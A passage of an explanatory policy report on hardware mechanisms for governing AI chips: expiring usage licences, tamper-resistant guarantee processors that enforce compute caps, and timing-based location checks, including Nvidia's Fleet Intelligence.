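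Automation makes it even harder to keep the holders independent. Petrie's calculation uses about 36 trillion licences over five years, or roughly 230,000 per second. Unless one signature could cover many blocks, the holders would need machines to approve nearly everything. If those machines all relied on the same register of approved chips, someone who altered the register could get valid signatures without stealing any key.

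In Petrie's firmware design, anyone with Nvidia's firmware-signing key could still bypass the holders who approve licences. Requiring a minimum number of holders to approve each licence therefore protects the system only if the firmware-signing key has similar protection.

*Resourced Authority* treats whoever holds the signing key as the real authority over the chips, and custody of the key as a basic question of trust. The institutions for sharing that authority are even less developed than the circuits. Ansari found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and no settled answer to what should happen when one of them doesn't respond.

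### Hospitals, banks and armed forces

A hospital that uses AI to read scans, a bank that uses it to detect fraud and an army that uses it to analyse drone footage could all depend on the same licence issuer. If the issuer failed for long enough, all their chips would stop, even if they had separate data centres and backup generators. Ma and Forzani make a similar objection to full-chip shutdown, which they call a single point of failure.

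Armed forces could find even a reliable licence issuer unacceptable, because an enemy would have reason to attack it and a foreign government that issued the licences could threaten to withhold them. Ansari describes the power to disable chips remotely as a single point of geopolitical leverage. He contrasts it with the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with governments' consent and can't shut them down remotely.

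One reply is that chips with local expiry stop when their licences run out, not on a remote command. An intruder who took over the issuer could block renewals but could not stop the chips immediately, so engineers would have until the existing licences expired to repair the damage. This is an advantage over a stop command, which someone who stole the key could use to halt a whole fleet at once.

The grace period determines how long engineers would have to fix an outage. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical deliveries as a backup. If owners had 30-day licences and always renewed them with 15 days left, an outage of up to 15 days would stop no chips. If they waited until the last day, with renewal dates spread evenly, a ten-day outage would stop about a third of the chips. But longer licences also let smugglers keep using chips for longer after the regulator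 cuts them off. Any law that requires licences, such as the one Foster plans, would have to balance these two risks.

A power cut could remove the grace period. In Petrie's embedded design, every block starts with an allowance of zero, so a hospital that lost power and its network connection in the same storm would need new licences before its chips could do any work. The firmware design handles this better because a GPU could keep several licences in local memory and use another one when it restarted. However, stored licences would also help an owner trying to evade the regulator.

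Protection against tampering could also cause wrongful shutdowns. Petrie suggests circuits that detect voltage disturbances and reset the allowance. In his earlier design, a disagreement between usage meters could cancel the rest of a licence. An ordinary fault in the power supply or a meter might trigger the same response as an attack.

Another reply is to slow chips down instead of stopping them. Most hospitals would notice little difference between a shutdown and RAND's 1% of normal performance. The strongest controls in the Princeton design leave 20%, so an answer that normally took five seconds might take 25. That delay would be tolerable for summarising patient records but perhaps not for guiding an operation, and it could make a military system that needed to react quickly useless.

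Of these replies, only slowing has been tested, and only in simulation, by Ma and Forzani. Petrie reports no trial of local expiry or grace periods, and Ansari's survey describes no working off-switch that could be used for one. If a firmware prototype really would take about three months, a first trial might not have to wait for new hardware, but Nvidia would have to sign the firmware. A useful trial would cut power and network access to a group of licensed GPUs at the same time, then measure how long they took to resume work.

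## Designs for a sealed processor that checks rules on the chip

Most usage licences limit how long a chip runs, not what it computes. In April 2025 a three-part report commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency, proposed hardware that would check the computation. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes a small computer called a guarantee processor, sealed in an enclosure with an AI chip. The processor's firmware would check the chip's work against agreed rules, then either report whether the owner had followed them or block work that broke them.

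### The data path

Petrie and Aarne, who wrote the technical part, would put the guarantee processor on the path that data and instructions must take to reach the AI chip. They call a component in this position an interlock. The interlock would decrypt incoming data and let the guarantee processor examine it before the chip received it. Results would leave by the same route, and the interlock would encrypt them.

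The guarantee processor could read the training data, the model and the instructions. It could block any of them from reaching the chip, halt the output, or withhold encryption keys from other devices. Only encrypted data and short signed statements would leave the enclosure. In the mildest version, the owner would decide whether to show anyone the statements.

When chips form a cluster, each guarantee processor would create a key for its outgoing data and share the key only with approved recipients. This could restrict a training run to a fixed group of chips. To save work, each sender would use the same key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke open one device could read what its partners sent to the whole group, and perhaps forge messages from them.

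Encryption also takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with the wider network would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. They estimate about 3% for NVLink, the fast connection between neighbouring GPUs, and about 11% for the GPU's own memory.

For a quick retrofit, Petrie and Aarne favour turning the server's network card into the guarantee processor, because several firms make such cards and Amazon already uses its own as a security barrier. But this version would observe less of the GPUs' traffic. In a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink, and the network cards only connect the rack to others. To check what happened inside the rack, the card would have to read the GPUs' memory directly. They acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake those readings, because they pass through other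 components before reaching the card.

### Counting towards a cap

Suppose a treaty capped the training of any one model at 10²⁶ operations. Each guarantee processor would first need a count of the operations performed by its own chip. It could get this count from the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or the chip's power use. An owner would find it harder to falsify all three consistently than to falsify any one of them.

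The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the calculations that the owner declared. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one result in 192, an owner who falsified 1,000 results would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice (0.9948¹⁰⁰⁰). However, rechecking can't detect work that the owner never declared. Detecting it requires a trustworthy meter, which the published counting method assumes the guarantee processor has.

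The method then combines the counts of many chips:

1. The owner switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and its count restarts at zero under a new session number.
2. Whenever a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
3. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For a session already in the log, it keeps the higher count.
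4. The total for a result is the sum of the counts in its log.

If L(s) is the count for session s in the receiver's log and M(s) is the count in the log that arrives, the rule is

L(s) becomes max(L(s), M(s)), and total = sum of L(s) over all sessions.

For example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If the chips kept only running totals, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. With separate entries for each chip, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

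The total is an upper limit because it includes everything a chip has done since its last restart that could have influenced the result. If a developer moved a chip to a new project without restarting it, the new project's total would include the old count.

An owner could try to evade the cap by stopping a run just below it, exporting the half-trained model, and loading that model, disguised as training data, into a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest two defences. An auditor could inspect samples of the outside data and vouch for its hash, or the guarantee processor could accept only data whose hash had been on record for, say, three months. With that delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or more than two years. A delay of a few seconds might be enough against runs that secretly exchange results while in progress.

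At the end, the guarantee processors would add up the log and sign a statement that the model with a certain hash took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The verifier would check the signature and which version of the rules applied, without receiving the exact total, the model or the data. If auditors have to vouch for the training data, they would see some of it, so the privacy would be incomplete. The statement can also be trusted only if the signing key stays secret, which was the weak point in the 2025 attacks on server processors.

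A developer might also have to show that it had never trained a model above the cap. It would then need statements accounting for the full capacity of all its chips, including idle time. If the treaty called for enforcement, the guarantee processor could instead block any operation that would take a model over the cap.

People could get round the cap even if the count were accurate. An owner could train ten specialised models separately, each below the limit, and send each question to the most suitable one. Someone could also train a finished model further on chips without guarantee processors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that dividing a system into small models would limit its intelligence, and that further training elsewhere would probably improve a model no more than a tenfold increase in computation would. It offers no experiments on either point, and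 suggests setting the limits cautiously.

### Enclosures that show or answer tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows when somebody has opened it, may deter an owner who wants to appear compliant. It won't deter a state that openly leaves a treaty and keeps its chips. To stop such a state, the enclosure has to detect tampering and erase the chip's keys or disable the chip before the attacker can get round the rules.

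A fine conductive mesh embedded in the walls can detect an intrusion, because its electrical resistance changes if someone cuts or drills through it. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power is off. Petrie and Aarne suggest disabling the chip by discharging large capacitors into it, or by triggering thousands of built-in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently. Capacitors could be added to existing boards, but antifuses would need a new chip.

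In the overview's design, the tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A faulty sensor could still set off the response and destroy a working chip. If 0.1% of 100,000 accelerators had a false alarm each year, their owner would lose 100 a year.

Makers of hardware security modules, small sealed computers that guard cryptographic keys, have used such protections for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for these modules. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although researchers extracted a key from an older IBM model. The overview calls for an enclosure that can resist "even highly-motivated nation states", but Petrie and Aarne think such attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to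 estimate.

### The RP2350 challenge

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to the first person to read a secret stored in the permanent memory of its RP2350 microcontroller. The chip runs only signed code and has detectors meant to halt it if someone disturbs its supply voltage. Nobody won in the first month, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid attacks and paid $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security company it had hired separately, found a fifth, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*.

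| Attacker | Method | Result | Remedy for existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cut power to the permanent memory at a precise moment during startup | Debugging access came back on | None |
| Marius Muench | Disturbed the supply voltage so that the chip skipped an instruction | The chip ran unsigned code | A security setting |
| Kévin Courdesses | Fired a laser pulse at the exposed back of the chip | The signature check examined the wrong data and passed | None |
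| IOActive | Imaged the memory with an ion beam | Nearly read the stored bits, in pairs | Store secrets in a scrambled form |
| Hextree | Caused two faults with electromagnetic pulses | Locked memory became readable | Turn off updates by USB |

All five attacks needed physical access, and Muench said his took months. Afterwards, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its voltage detectors worked and how much a laser attack would cost. The attackers later described their methods in a joint paper, *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025).

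A guarantee processor would need the same kinds of defence, and its designers would probably misjudge some of them too. But the RP2350 had no enclosure, so the results apply to an attacker who has already got through the mesh. IOActive's attack is the most worrying for this proposal because its team believes the method would work on antifuse memories in general, which many chips use to store their keys.

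The defence did better in a second challenge, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025), which asked for a way to recover an encryption key by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Nobody had succeeded after almost six months, and the company removed one of the protections to make the task easier (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). Public testing can therefore give a specific defence some credibility, as well as expose weak ones.

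### Heat and repairs

Security modules are small and run cool, whereas a Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure has to let this heat out without leaving an opening for a probe. A thin barrier could fit between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to conduct heat very well. In an air-cooled server, air could pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside. In a liquid-cooled server, a closed loop of coolant could pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne describe these options but report no tests of them.

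Accelerators also break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Many such faults could be fixed without opening an enclosure, but some couldn't, and every legitimate repair gives someone an opportunity to tamper with the hardware.

Larger enclosures are easier to fit because they don't have to match a particular chip, but they make the repair problem worse. If 2% of GPUs failed permanently each year, the chance of at least one failure within a year would be about 15% in an enclosure holding eight GPUs and about 77% in one holding a rack of 72. The owner could leave the dead GPUs in place and pay for spares. With four spares in the rack, the chance of running out within a year would be under 2%. Spares help less in Google's clusters, which link chips in a grid, because one dead chip disrupts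 the routes between the others.

### Who could change the rules

The firmware would need updates as AI methods changed and people found bugs. Several parties would share control of these updates, much as with the threshold signatures proposed for licences. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a small change to a number, such as the cap, might need fewer signatures than a new rule. An update could also change the list of signers, so anyone who once controlled enough signatures could keep control.

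If the device only reports, the owner can safely choose when to update, because each statement identifies the rules it was checked against. If the device enforces rules, however, an owner could keep the old ones by ignoring updates. To prevent this, the designers propose an expiring licence that specifies a minimum firmware version. This makes the guarantee processor an off-switch, with the same risks of wrongful shutdown as any licence.

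David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, wanted the chip to enforce its rules without reporting to anyone, with permanent restrictions on future rules to stop governments from adding surveillance later. The 2025 overview, which he co-wrote, judges much of that plan infeasible for early devices. Engineers would have to define "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for firmware to recognise one in an update, and write that firmware without a mistake, since nobody could correct it afterwards. The overview adds that whoever set the rules might not agree to limit their own future choices.

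A more modest safeguard is a baseline of permitted uses that no update can remove, such as the right to keep running small clusters after a licence expires. This would protect users such as hospitals from a complete shutdown, but any loophole in the baseline would also be permanent.

### Whether rivals could trust the device

The designers want the guarantee processor's circuits and firmware to be public, because a rival state would otherwise have no reason to believe they were free of backdoors. Publication alone might not be enough. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the proposal, Aarne and Petrie (2025) cite Dual EC, a published design suspected of hiding a weakness. They expect that rivals might have to design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. The enclosure would need joint design most, because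 engineers have no equivalent of a formal proof for a physical barrier.

If rival blocs couldn't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor, and the device could require the two processors' outputs to match. Neither bloc could then approve forbidden work alone. But the device would lock whenever the outputs differed, so either bloc could lock it by making its own processor give a different output. Three processors with a majority vote would avoid that problem, if the blocs could find a third maker they both trusted.

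Buyers would also need evidence that factories had built the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose placing inspectors from each bloc at the factories, allocating finished devices to customers at random, and closely examining about one device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Examining three in 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. The examiners could still miss look-alike cells, although a guarantee processor would be far smaller than a GPU and easier to image thoroughly.

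Sampling is nearly useless against a thief who wants to copy a model, because one altered device may be enough to copy it and the sample would include that device only 0.1% of the time.

The claim of trustworthiness is therefore plausible for one purpose, giving rivals more confidence that neither is secretly breaking a cap on a large scale. Even that would depend on conventional monitoring, because a state could build a hidden data centre from chips without guarantee processors. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie call for a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and expect intelligence agencies to look for cheating. The device is less attractive for an individual owner, because it would add a component that could read everything the chip did, and a flaw in that component's firmware could expose the owner's most valuable data.

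### What exists and what it would cost

Several of the ingredients are already on sale or published, including network cards that encrypt traffic, sealed security modules and open designs for roots of trust. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. The enclosure for a hot accelerator, the trustworthy meter and the software to check rules automatically are all still to be developed. Petrie and Aarne divide the work into four projects:

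| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 person-years to study existing network cards, then 10 to 40 to design a new circuit |
| Accurate record of what the chips computed | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checking of rules | 4 person-years for simple rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

With simple rules only, the work adds up to between 42 and 82 person-years. They put the cost of the whole effort at $10 million to $100 million. If the parts proved easy to fit to existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. Building them into new AI chips would take longer, and those chips might not displace older ones in frontier AI development until 3.7 to 7.9 years after the maker began work. They aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which even in April 2025 required an immediate start and the fastest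 of these estimates.

No complete prototype appears to have been published since. The idea has gained support in policy circles. For example, Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, would combine it with software safeguards, inspections and legal liability, but the paper makes a policy argument and does not test the hardware. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for highly secure AI systems, also calls for tamper protection around accelerators. It notes that buyers must involve chipmakers early because hardware features take years to develop.

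Other proposals would use existing chips to get some of the same benefits. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes auditing AI models inside the confidential-computing areas of current processors and GPUs, to keep the auditor's tests hidden from the developer and the developer's model hidden from the auditor. This needs no new enclosure, but according to the paper, a leak of the chips' secret keys would undermine it.

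## Checking where chips are by timing their replies

Export controls depend largely on which country a chip is in, and checking that requires far less of the chip than checking its computations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly enough must be close to the sender. The chip needs only a private key to prove that the answer is its own, and current Nvidia data-centre GPUs already have one. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to verify their chips' locations with its software, but it hasn't explained exactly how the software will do this.

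### How a reply limits the distance

A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it does in attestation, and sends the result back. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.

The signal has to travel there and back, so

distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2.

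Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a reply 5 milliseconds after sending its challenge, not counting the time the chip took to sign. The chip is then at most 500 km away if the signals travelled through fibre, or 750 km if they travelled through a vacuum. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

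| Round trip, less processing time | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does it rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only at fibre speed |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | No |

A busy network, an indirect route or an owner who delays the reply can all lengthen the round trip and make the chip seem farther away than it is. They can't make it seem nearer, because the signal can't travel faster than light and the chip can't reply early without knowing the random number, which it only learns when the challenge arrives.

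A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little. A chip registered in Singapore that took 30 milliseconds to answer might be in China, or in Singapore on a poor connection.

A chip that always takes the same time to sign is easier to locate than one that is only fast on average, because the server can't measure how long a particular signature took. Suppose one model of chip takes at least 8 milliseconds to sign but sometimes takes 12. The server can safely subtract only 8 from the reply time, because subtracting too much could make a distant chip seem near. When signing takes 12 milliseconds, the server counts the other 4 as travel time, which adds 400 km to the distance limit at fibre speed.

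Regulators would also have to decide what signal speed to assume. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, the speed of light in a vacuum is the safer assumption because no connection can beat it, but it gives chips less time to reply. To show that it is within 500 km, a chip has 5 milliseconds at fibre speed and only 3.3 at vacuum speed. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS thought that chips that are where their owners say they are might fail the stricter test more than half the time.

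### Using several landmarks

Timing replies to one landmark only places the chip within a circle, which can cover several countries. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds could be in either city. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip is at most 150 km from there, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it can't be in Singapore. With more landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

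The check has to be more precise when the place to be ruled out is closer. IAPS gives the examples of Seoul, about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. Assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a landmark in Seoul can rule out that a chip is in Qingdao if it gets a reply in under 4 milliseconds. A landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply in under 0.7 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad, and a small uncertainty about the chip's signing time could make that result unreliable.

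El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on reporting by IEEE Spectrum, compares the American plan to Apple's Find My feature. The comparison is a little misleading because timing only narrows a chip's location to a region. Satellite positioning would be far more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easy to fake, and the chip would have to report its own position, whereas with timing the landmark server takes the measurement.

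The number of landmarks a regulator needs depends on what it wants to know. If it already knows which data centre a chip should be in, a landmark nearby may be enough to confirm that the chip is there. Finding a chip that could be anywhere would take landmarks in many countries. IAPS thinks chipmakers should probably add, as soon as possible, a check that chips are outside restricted countries, but that locating chips anywhere still needs more research.

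### Slow replies and silent chips

Internet traffic often takes an indirect route. Moscow and New York are 7,500 km apart, but IAPS describes a message between them that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered about 11,050 km. Even with no other delay, timing a round trip over that route would show only that the other end was within 11,050 km of the server.

Repeating the test helps with congestion because one fast reply is enough. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would give about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Repetition doesn't help if every route is too long or the nearest landmark is too far away. If a landmark is 1,000 km from an honest chip, no number of attempts can show that the chip is within 500 km of it.

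A chip that is switched off, in storage or disconnected from the internet can't reply. Some owners have good reasons to keep a data centre offline, as a defence ministry might. IAPS suggests that regulators treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, which is sensible as long as suspicion leads only to further questions. If 2% of a fleet of 100,000 chips were broken, in reserve or offline for maintenance, the regulator would have 2,000 chips to account for even if nobody had moved any.

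Missing replies are a particular problem early in a chip's life, because a chip in transit or in a warehouse is not connected to anything. If smugglers divert a shipment on the way, its chips might never reply to a landmark. The regulator would learn only that the chips had failed to appear, and only if it knew when to expect them. A register of exported chips and their delivery dates would make a missing reply much more informative.

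The calculation locates the signing key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. Researchers have extracted keys from server processors but have not publicly reported doing so from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. In small tests, the method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs. A whole fleet would be a harder test, because failing to recognise even 1% of genuine GPUs would mean wrongly flagging 1,000 in a fleet of 100,000.

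How much these weaknesses matter depends on who owns the chips. IAPS distinguishes three kinds of owner: companies that would spend little on cheating, companies that would spend a lot to cheat secretly, and states that don't mind being caught. It expects timing combined with a central register to make large-scale deception impractical for most owners other than states. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible because an ordinary reseller probably couldn't copy keys from thousands of GPUs.

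### Accuracy, trials and cost

IAPS puts the accuracy of timing methods in general at about 10 to 1,000 km. It also cites a 2023 algorithm with a median error below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful and well placed. Half of that algorithm's errors would still exceed the median, which could matter near a border.

The algorithms that get within 10 km estimate the most likely position from the network's typical delays, so unusual delays, accidental or deliberate, can push the estimate in the wrong direction. The speed-of-light limit is much less precise, but extra delay can only widen the area where the chip could be. A median error measured on cooperative computers is therefore a poor guide to how well a check would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

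Blockchain developers have worked on detecting operators who lie about their location, because some networks pay more for machines in particular places. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) criticises traditional timing methods for concentrating on noise and being very vulnerable to participants who deliberately break the rules. Its protocol adds signatures to ordinary timing messages and combines the measurements so that it can tolerate a large share of dishonest participants, including the machines that do the timing. An export authority would probably run its own landmarks or hire trusted companies to run them, but it would still benefit from being able to tolerate a compromised landmark.

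There is less evidence from AI chips themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method was successfully demonstrated on Nvidia's H100, but doesn't say who did it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which argues for location checks, also mentions a demonstration on H100s. No detailed results appear to be public. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can answer a timed challenge, but it is hard to judge how a worldwide system would perform without the distances, error rates and number of chips.

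A useful trial would place a few hundred GPUs in several countries and test them for months over ordinary business connections. It would measure how often chips in the right place failed the check, how many of those failures cleared on retesting, and how much the signing time varied. A second team, using its own hardware and with permission, could then try to defeat the check. Officials need both parts to know how many false alarms to expect and how much to trust a pass.

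The landmark network itself should be cheap. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, or less than $10 per chip for a fleet of 100,000. Such a system had not yet been built on this scale, so the estimate could easily be several times too low, but the cost would still be small compared with the price of the chips.

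In the CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared the costs and benefits of timing checks and physical inspections. They found timing checks more cost-effective, and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a few inspections. Combining them suits a one-sided test, because fast replies clear most of the chips and inspectors can concentrate on the rest.

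The savings depend heavily on the number of false alarms. If 100,000 chips were where their owners said they were, but 1% still failed after repeated tests, someone would have to account for 1,000 chips. That might take one visit if they were all in the same building, but far more work if they were spread over 50 sites in 20 countries. A regulator that assumed signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum and used too few landmarks could save money on servers but then spend far more on inspectors.

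### From optional tool to requirement

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described an unreleased feature that Nvidia had demonstrated privately. Customers could choose to install it as a software update. It would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was considering support for older ones.

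The product, Fleet Intelligence, was a broader tool for managing data centres. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026. Converge Digest (2026) reported that it was free for owners of systems based on Hopper, Blackwell or Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. It was optional for most owners. When Nvidia first presented the software, Jacobs observed in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a weak defence against smuggling, because smugglers could decline to install it.

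Nvidia then began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relays a Bloomberg report from November 2026. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips, so companies had a strong incentive to enrol, though they could still refuse.

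On 30 November, Nvidia made the tool compulsory, but only for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI. CBS News reported that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be.

Nvidia gave no start date and did not say how it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It has not published any penalties or enforcement procedures either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell more chips to a company that didn't comply, which would be a serious threat to a neocloud that depended on them but less of a threat to a shell company that planned to buy only once.

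Nvidia's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs measures how widely customers have deployed the tool, not how many diverted chips it has found. As Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out, Nvidia hasn't given the total number of relevant GPUs, so nobody can calculate what share the tool covers. The figure also doesn't show how many of those GPUs are outside the United States or how many have passed a timed location check. Customers who volunteer for monitoring are probably less likely than others to be hiding something.

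### What Fleet Intelligence collects and who sees it

Owners install a small program, called an agent, on each server. It reads data from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's technical description, from May 2026, divides the service's work into keeping an inventory, reporting on health and checking integrity by attestation. Jacobs lists much of what an operator can see on the dashboard:

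- where each GPU is;
- how heavily it and its memory are in use;
- how well it communicates with other GPUs;
- its power use, including short surges, and signs of overheating;
- its driver version and software settings.

Attestation makes some of this harder to falsify, but TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence offers it only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100, a Hopper chip, can also produce attestation reports, so the limitation seems to be in Nvidia's tool rather than the chip. If TecnoAndroid is right, the evidence about Hopper chips is weaker because it depends more on software the owner controls.

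It is also unclear how much of the location evidence comes from timed replies. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relaying an article in The Register, says the system takes measurements that include network delay, signs them with the GPU's built-in certificate, and sends them to Nvidia's attestation server. If Nvidia's server does the timing, the speed-of-light limit applies. If the agent measures the delay on the owner's machine, the signature shows which GPU signed the report but not that the reported delay is correct. Nvidia could settle this by publishing the protocol.

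Accounts differ on what Nvidia can see. Jacobs writes that the company can tell if its chips appear in a forbidden region, while Tom's Hardware reports that it doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Both could be true if customers can choose what to share, or if Nvidia stores data that its staff don't routinely examine. The difference may not matter much for customers required to use the software, since its purpose for them is to show the US Commerce Department where the chips are. The published descriptions mention audits but no continuous feed to the government.

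Nvidia has released the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and redistribute it, and explains how to build the program from source. The agent also uses existing open-source components for monitoring and attestation. An owner can therefore check what the agent reads and where it sends the data, but can't inspect what the cloud service does with the data after they reach Nvidia's servers. Releasing the agent's code also doesn't make the GPU's firmware public.

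### Whether a location check is privileged access

The Fleet Intelligence agent is ordinary software on the server that the owner can remove, so it isn't itself a privileged access mechanism. But the attestation it requests comes from the chip and gives an outsider information that the owner isn't supposed to be able to alter. A timed location check is therefore a limited form of privileged access that lets someone else observe the chip but not change, restrict or stop it. Making the check compulsory reduces the owner's practical freedom to refuse it but doesn't affect what the chip can do.

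Joseph Hoefer, a critic of the Chip Security Act, argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) that tracking would quickly become a cybersecurity weakness. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that software-based checks use attestation functions that chips already have, so they add no hardware vulnerabilities. This is true as long as the check needs no new firmware, but an agent on every server, an outside connection and a central service all give an intruder something new to attack.

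Nvidia's release notes for version 1.3.0 of the agent list a change to prevent SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an attacker slip database commands into an ordinary request. The notes contain no sign that anyone exploited the flaw, and fixing such flaws in public is good practice, but the example shows that even a program meant only to read data can have security flaws. A malicious update would be more dangerous, since an intruder who took over Nvidia's release process could try to run code on every server that installed it. Owners can reduce that risk by reviewing each version of the agent and building it themselves, although many probably won't.

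Hoefer's other main worry was that tracking would reveal sensitive sites. A landmark server's measurements show only that a chip with a certain identity is within a few hundred kilometres, which would rarely help anyone find a building. But someone who stole the fuller records in Fleet Intelligence could learn how many GPUs a company had, which were busy and when it seemed to be training a large model. That would be useful to a competitor or to a foreign military planning an attack on data centres.

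Careless handling of data from another Nvidia monitoring tool, DCGM Exporter, has let outsiders learn a lot about other organisations' GPUs. In October 2026, the security company Lava found public monitoring pages that listed more than 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Anyone could read each GPU's model and unique identifier without logging in. Lava could also see how busy the GPUs were, and nearly 60% were idle when it looked. The owners had left these pages open, so the discovery doesn't show a leak from Fleet Intelligence.

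The same search found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 GPUs at internet addresses registered in China. Lava cautioned that the hardware could be elsewhere, because owners can route their traffic through another country. A fast signed reply to a landmark in China would have shown that the chips were there, but a smuggler has no reason to allow one. The main practical weakness of location checks is that they work best for owners who want to prove their chips are in the right place. For other owners, they mostly produce a list of chips whose location is unconfirmed.

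Even a perfect location check would not show who was using a chip. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classifies verifying users separately from verifying location. Trading Center gives the example of a server that stays in the same room while its operator rents it to a different customer, who may be in another country. The location is still correct, but the new customer may not be allowed to use the chip. The Commerce Department introduced rules on remote access on 19 November 2026, and enforcing them depends on checking customers' identities.

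Jacobs reports that Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence only to monitor GPUs, with no way to disable them or change their behaviour remotely. Owners can check the agent's code for commands that would do either.

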